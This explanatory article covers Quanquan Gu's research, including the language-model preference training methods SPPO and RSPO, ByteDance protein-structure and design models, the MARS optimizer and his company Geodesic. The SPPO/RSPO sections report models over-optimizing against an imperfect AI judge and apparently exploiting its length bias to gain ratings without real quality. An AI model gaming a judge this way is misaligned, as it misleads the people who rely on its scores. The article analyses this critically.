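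SPPO treats training as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt. Each model's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. Here, the equilibrium strategy is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. For the three answers above, that model gives each one with probability one third. Wu and colleagues took this goal from research on dueling bandits, where it is called the von Neumann winner.

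To approach the equilibrium, each round makes answers more probable if they tend to beat the current model's answers:

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × e^(η P(y beats π_old))

Here π(y) is the probability of writing answer y, and η is the step size. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and A beats B 80% of the time. An answer compared with itself counts as a 50% win. A's average win rate against the model is therefore (50% + 80%)/2 = 65%, and B's is 35%. With η = 1, the weights are 0.5 × e^0.65 and 0.5 × e^0.35, so A's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.57. After ten rounds it is about 0.95.

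A language model has too many possible answers to list, so SPPO samples five per prompt and has a judge compare them. It keeps the best and the worst, then trains the model to move each one's log-ratio toward η × (win rate − ½), which is positive for a winning answer and negative for a losing one. Wu and colleagues chose this partly because losses based on pairs, such as DPO's, may widen the gap between the two answers without making the better one more probable. The SPACE experiments later showed the same problem in SPIN.

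Wu and colleagues proved that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. The proof assumes that the language model can represent each update exactly. In the experiments, they ran three rounds and tested the latest model rather than the average, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

### Win rates and AI judges

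The experiments used about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, a third in each round, and no example answers. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons, judged the answers. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 17.1% to 28.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. The best result for repeated rounds of DPO was 26.4%, by a Mistral model from the company Snorkel.

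AI thus judged the answers both in training and in the main test. AlpacaEval adjusts for length because GPT-4 Turbo tends to favor long answers. PairRM has the same bias, and Wu and colleagues suspected that a rival method, IPO, had exploited it by producing longer answers. SPPO's answers also grew longer, from an average of 1,676 characters to 2,163. On the six tests used for SPIN, most of which have fixed correct answers, SPPO's average score rose only from 65.7 to 66.8 in the second round and fell to 66.4 in the third.

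One of the paper's own examples shows why people should also check the model's answers, though a single example proves little. The prompt contains a scene from a television comedy and asks how a young doctor is related to an older one. After the first two rounds, the model correctly and briefly answers that they are father and child. After the third, it gives a long answer that says the two are not related but ends with the correct code for parent and child.

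### RSPO: staying close to the starting model

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), including Yuan and Gu, continued SPPO for nine rounds and found that no later model beat the one from the third. Their explanation is that PairRM is most reliable on answers like those of the starting model, and each round moves further away from them. The result suggests that SPPO over-optimized, raising its PairRM scores at the expense of real quality, though Wu and colleagues had believed it did not.

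RSPO adds a penalty for this drift to SPPO's loss. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

where μ is the starting model. In the example with answers A and B, the divergence is about 0.01 after one round and 0.50 after ten. The penalty therefore hardly affects the first steps but increasingly resists later ones. For Mistral, Tang and colleagues combined this penalty with its mirror image, KL(μ‖π).

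| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| RSPO, round 1 | 23.2% | 21.1% | 1,763 |
| RSPO, round 2 | 27.9% | 27.4% | 1,992 |
| RSPO, round 3 | 35.4% | 38.3% | 2,286 |

RSPO also made the answers more varied. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B, and the researchers had tuned the penalty for each model. The theory also improved because, under certain assumptions, the latest model itself converges, not just the average over all rounds. It approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

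The group has since studied such penalties in the simpler setting of bandits. ML Anthology's *Gu, Quanquan* lists a 2026 paper by Qingyue Zhao, Ji, Heyang Zhao, Tong Zhang and Gu on learning from previously collected data with a penalty from a broad family that includes KL. It also lists a 2025 paper in which Wu, Gu and three coauthors proposed a more general preference model to replace Bradley–Terry. In SPPO, the size of an update depends on how far an answer's win rate is from one half. *S-SPPO* (2026) also accounts for how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

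### What these papers mean by alignment

In SPIN, a model is aligned when its answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. In SPPO and RSPO, it is aligned when a judge tends to prefer its answers. These goals are useful for a chatbot but narrower than alignment in the wider sense. The papers do not examine whether a model would deceive its users, behave differently when unobserved, or accept correction, and their main tests do not measure how it responds to dangerous requests. TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test. RSPO's evaluation also includes honesty scores, although another AI model assigns them.

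The decline in SPPO's later rounds is still relevant to safety because it is a small, measurable case of a system getting better ratings from an imperfect judge without getting better at what the judge is supposed to measure. Tang and colleagues treat this as a performance problem, and in their impact statement they expect no significant new risks beyond those that generally come with improving language models.

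## ByteDance, large-scale training and a new company, 2023–2026

In 2023 Gu joined ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of the company behind TikTok. He kept his post at UCLA, where his group published SPIN and SPPO during this period. At ByteDance he worked first on proteins and drug discovery, and from early 2025 also on language model pretraining.

ByteDance developed two of the protein projects, SeedFold and SeedProteo, on its own, and a third, DPLM, with Nanjing University. The optimizer MARS was a joint project of UCLA and ByteDance.

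### DPLM: a language model for proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, so a model can learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

To train DPLM, a diffusion protein language model, the algorithm hides a random share of the amino acids in a chain, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To generate a new protein, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in the chain over many rounds. This suits proteins better than the left-to-right generation most chatbots use, because amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once it folds. A researcher can also keep a useful fragment unchanged and have DPLM generate the rest of the protein around it. Its successor, DPLM-2, also represents the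 folded shape as a string of symbols, so it can generate a sequence and its structure together.

### SeedFold: a wider AlphaFold

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so drug designers want to know how the two fit together. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the positions of the atoms in the combined structure. *SeedFold* (Yi Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept most of AlphaFold 3's design but used a larger model.

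The model first compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The model stores what it infers in a table with a cell for every pair of positions, and refines the table by looking at three positions at a time. If A is 10 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C must be between 5 and 15 apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). A final module starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step until it reaches a structure consistent with the table.

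In the standard version, each cell of the table holds 128 numbers. The SeedFold team increased this to 512, which raised the model's size from 432 million to 923 million parameters, and found that widening the cells helped more than adding layers. The computation needed to check every group of three positions grows with the cube of the complex's length, so 1,000 positions give a billion combinations. A second version, SeedFold-Linear, replaces the direct comparisons with a calculation that grows only with the square of the length, or a million for the same complex. In practice, this cut memory use by a factor of two to three.

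A larger model also needs more data. Experiments had supplied only about 180,000 training structures, so the team added predictions by AlphaFold 2, an earlier model, to reach 26.5 million. This technique, called distillation, can also pass on the older model's mistakes.

The table compares both versions with AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench, a test of structure prediction. The first row scores how well the model reproduces distances within a single protein, from 0 to 1. The other rows give the percentage of predictions that came close enough to the experimental structure. A ligand is a small molecule that binds to a protein, as many drugs do, and an antigen is what an antibody binds to.

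| Task | SeedFold | SeedFold-Linear | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single protein | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.88 |
| Protein–protein | 74.0% | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| Antibody–antigen | 53.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| Protein–ligand | 63.1% | 66.5% | 64.9% |
| Protein–RNA | 65.3% | 61.8% | 62.3% |
| Protein–DNA | 72.6% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

ByteDance's two versions, SeedFold and SeedFold-Linear, outperform AlphaFold 3 on five of the six tasks in this test, but only if one picks the better version for each. AlphaFold 3 beats both on DNA, and it also beats SeedFold on ligands and SeedFold-Linear on antibodies and RNA. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 therefore oversimplifies in *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026) when it says SeedFold was the first model in the world to surpass AlphaFold 3 on this test. SeedFold's clearest gain is on antibodies, where evolutionary comparison helps least because the loops that bind the target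 vary so much.

The extra training data may partly explain the weak result on DNA, since AlphaFold 2 predicts only proteins. But AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict RNA either, and SeedFold had the best result on RNA.

### SeedProteo: designing a protein that binds

*SeedProteo* (Qu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, designing a new protein to bind to a given target. It turns the folding architecture into a generator that starts from noise and produces a structure with all its atoms. The generator feeds its own partly finished structure back in as a guide, which makes the process more stable. It then chooses the amino acid sequence by minimizing an energy function over the whole chain, so that each choice depends on the others.

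The team tested two settings, one tuned for reliability and one for variety, on ten targets that included insulin and PD-L1, a protein that many cancer drugs act on. SeedProteo had a higher success rate than the open-source methods in the comparison. Success meant passing checks on a computer, and a protein that passes may still fail to bind in a test tube. On a measure of how much the designs differ from known proteins, the variety setting scored best on six targets, tied on a seventh and scored lower than another method, RFDiffusion3, on two. No other method had a score on the tenth. Designs from the reliability setting were less novel.

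### Who led what

GMT8 Press reported that Gu had led the AI work on drug discovery since joining ByteDance. A different name appears in an article by Cheng Zi, *ByteDance spins out drug discovery unit to test AI4S commercialization*. There the head of the AI drug discovery unit is Kai Liu, and the unit dates from 2021, two years before Gu arrived. It has about 50 core members. (AI4S is short for "AI for science".)

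Both accounts may be right. Cheng Zi adds that ByteDance later merged a separate protein structure prediction team into Liu's unit. The company also seems to have had more than one group working on the same problems, since the papers compare SeedFold with Protenix on FoldBench and SeedProteo with PXDesign, and Protenix and PXDesign are also ByteDance models. Both papers list Gu as technical lead. The project leads were Yi Zhou and Chan Lu for SeedFold and Wei Qu for SeedProteo.

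Accounts also differ on Gu's role in ByteDance's work on language models. In early 2025 he joined the pretraining effort and founded a team for optimization and scaling, which worked on Seed 2.0, the company's family of language models. Such a team studies how to train a model with less computation and how results from small training runs carry over to large ones. Chinese press reports called Gu the head of pretraining, but in his own post he claimed only that team. Gu's account is more credible because people rarely understate their own jobs.

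Gu's UCLA page lists him as an associate professor, while his X profile uses "Professor". The two don't necessarily conflict, because "professor" can be a general title for any faculty member. The university page is the better guide to his rank.

### MARS: variance reduction for large models

Variance reduction had been one of Gu's main subjects since his time in Virginia, but it had seen little use in training large neural networks. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), with Gu as last author, tried to change that in *MARS* ("make variance reduction shine").

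Most language models are trained with AdamW or a similar optimizer. AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which smooths out the noise from individual batches. It also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradients, so that parameters with small gradients still move. But momentum is out of date, because most of the gradients in it come from earlier parameter values.

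MARS corrects for this. It computes the gradient of the current batch at both the new and the previous parameters, and replaces the ordinary gradient with

c = ∇ℓ(w_new) + γ · β/(1 − β) · [∇ℓ(w_new) − ∇ℓ(w_old)]

where β is the weight that the running average gives to the past, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If c is longer than 1, MARS shortens it to length 1. The rest works as in AdamW: the average m becomes βm + (1 − β)c.

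The odd-looking factor β/(1 − β) has a purpose. With γ = 1, the new average works out as

β[m + ∇ℓ(w_new) − ∇ℓ(w_old)] + (1 − β)∇ℓ(w_new)

so the old average moves by the change in the gradient before the new gradient joins it. Take a single parameter, ignore the shortening, and suppose that the average is 2.0, the true gradient has just fallen to 1.9, and β is 0.95. The current batch is an unusual one, with a gradient of 5.0 at the old point and 4.8 at the new one. Ordinary momentum gives 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 4.8 = 2.14. With the full correction, the result is 0.95 × (2.0 − 0.2) + 0.05 × 4.8 = 1.95, which is much closer to 1.9. As in SVRG, most of the batch's noise cancels.

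In practice, Yuan and colleagues used a much weaker correction, with γ = 0.025, which moves the average in the example only from 2.14 to about 2.135. But momentum carries each correction into later steps, so the corrections would add up to about 0.1 if the gradient kept changing in the same direction.

Two gradients per batch also take about twice the computation. The team therefore offered a version that takes less computation by reusing the gradient saved from the previous step, and used it for their main experiments. Because the saved gradient comes from a different batch, the noise no longer cancels as the theory describes, so the justification for this version has to come from how well it trains.

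The largest model in the GPT-2 experiments had 770 million parameters and trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. MARS needed about 27 billion tokens (pieces of text) to reach a loss for which AdamW needed 50 billion. After 50 billion tokens each, however, the model trained with MARS scored only about two points higher than the one trained with AdamW on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (44.2% against 42.3%). Leading models are also far larger, and the advantage may not carry over to them.

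### Leaving ByteDance

On June 1, 2026, Gu announced on X that he was leaving ByteDance after about three years. Reports that month conflicted on whether ByteDance would spin off its drug discovery business. Cheng Zi, citing people familiar with the matter, wrote that the spin-off had begun. In this account, ByteDance would keep a controlling stake in the new company, which would take over the unit's staff, algorithms and drug candidates, keep using ByteDance's cloud service for computing power, and raise money from outside investors. Cheng Zi also wrote that a small number of employees left when ByteDance merged the teams, but didn't name them or mention Gu.

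Gu founded a separate company, Geodesic Intelligence, in June 2026. By November it had 15 people and a few hundred GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The company says it wants to build AGI and find the shortest path from biology to medicine. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface.

Geodesic has three connected projects. NovaAtom predicts structures, NovaDDE is a workbench for scientific reasoning and drug discovery, and NovaLab tests candidates in a laboratory. The company plans to use the laboratory results for further training. Without such results, a structure model learns mostly from molecules that other people chose to study. Designed molecules that fail to bind also provide useful information. Geodesic offers its tools to drug companies and researchers, but it isn't yet clear whether it will also develop its own drugs.

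### NovaAtom-Lite and its rivals

Geodesic released its first model, NovaAtom-Lite, on November 10, 2026. It predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen from the sequences of proteins, DNA and RNA and a description of any small molecules, and it estimates its own confidence. By then IsoDDE, a drug design system that Isomorphic Labs (2026) had presented in February, had replaced AlphaFold 3 as the model to beat. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of protein–ligand prediction. 凤凰网 claims that SeedFold forced Isomorphic Labs to bring out IsoDDE. That is doubtful, because the SeedFold paper had appeared only weeks earlier, in December.

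On FoldBench's 172 antibody–antigen interfaces, NovaAtom-Lite succeeded on 79.1%, 31 percentage points more than AlphaFold 3 and 3.5 more than IsoDDE. The lead over IsoDDE comes to six interfaces, too few to establish that either system is better. On 558 protein–ligand interfaces, NovaAtom-Lite reached 77.1%, compared with 66.5% for the better SeedFold version.

The result also depends on how many times the model runs. Each run starts from different random numbers, and the model then selects the prediction with the highest confidence.

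| Runs | Success on antibody–antigen interfaces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% |
| 5 | 79.1% |
| 25 | 81.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% |
| Best prediction, chosen with the answer known | 88.4% |

With a single run, NovaAtom-Lite would score slightly below IsoDDE. The last row shows that for about one interface in twenty, the model produced a good structure but selected a worse one, so selection is part of the remaining problem.

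Hints improve the model's predictions more than extra runs do. When researchers specified one pair of amino acids that touch, one from the antibody and one from the antigen, the model's success rate rose from 79.1% to 91.3% on one set of antibodies and from 66.1% to 88.8% on another. Laboratories often have this kind of information before they know the full structure.

The Runs N' Poses test sorts its cases by how closely they resemble known structures. On the 63 least familiar ligands, NovaAtom-Lite succeeded 47.6% of the time and AlphaFold 3 24%, while on the most familiar ones both succeeded about 90% of the time. NovaAtom-Lite therefore does better than AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar molecules, but its success rate still drops by nearly half between familiar and unfamiliar cases. That drop counts against 凤凰网's conclusion that the model has learned the underlying physics and isn't just recalling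 examples, since a model that had learned the physics should not depend so heavily on resemblance to known structures.

KRAS, a protein involved in many cancers, was long a difficult drug target because its surface has few places for a molecule to bind. Some drugs fit into a pocket that is normally closed, so a model has to predict how the protein changes shape as well as where the drug goes. For one mutant form of KRAS, NovaAtom-Lite placed the drug within 0.98 ångströms of its true position, while another model, OpenDDE, was off by 17.74 ångströms.

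### What Gu has said about AI

In November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Gu said ten years was too slow and that his company wanted to cut drug development time to four years. The article presents this as a reply to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into ten. The headline overstates Gu's aim as curing cancer in four years. Developing one new drug in four years would be a great improvement on the 13 years the article gives for an average drug, but it would not cure cancer.

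Even the smaller goal requires more than better predictions. Structure models speed up the search for a drug candidate, but the candidate must still go through laboratory work and trials in patients. Cheng Zi names this long validation as a main reason AI drug discovery is hard to turn into a business.

Gu has said on X that a larger model, NovaAtom-Pro, will follow. According to his UCLA page, his research aims to build the foundations of language models, reinforcement learning and generative AI, and to use them "to accelerate scientific discovery". Neither that page nor the coverage of Geodesic includes a statement by Gu on AI in mathematics, AI that improves AI, the risks of advanced AI or its regulation.
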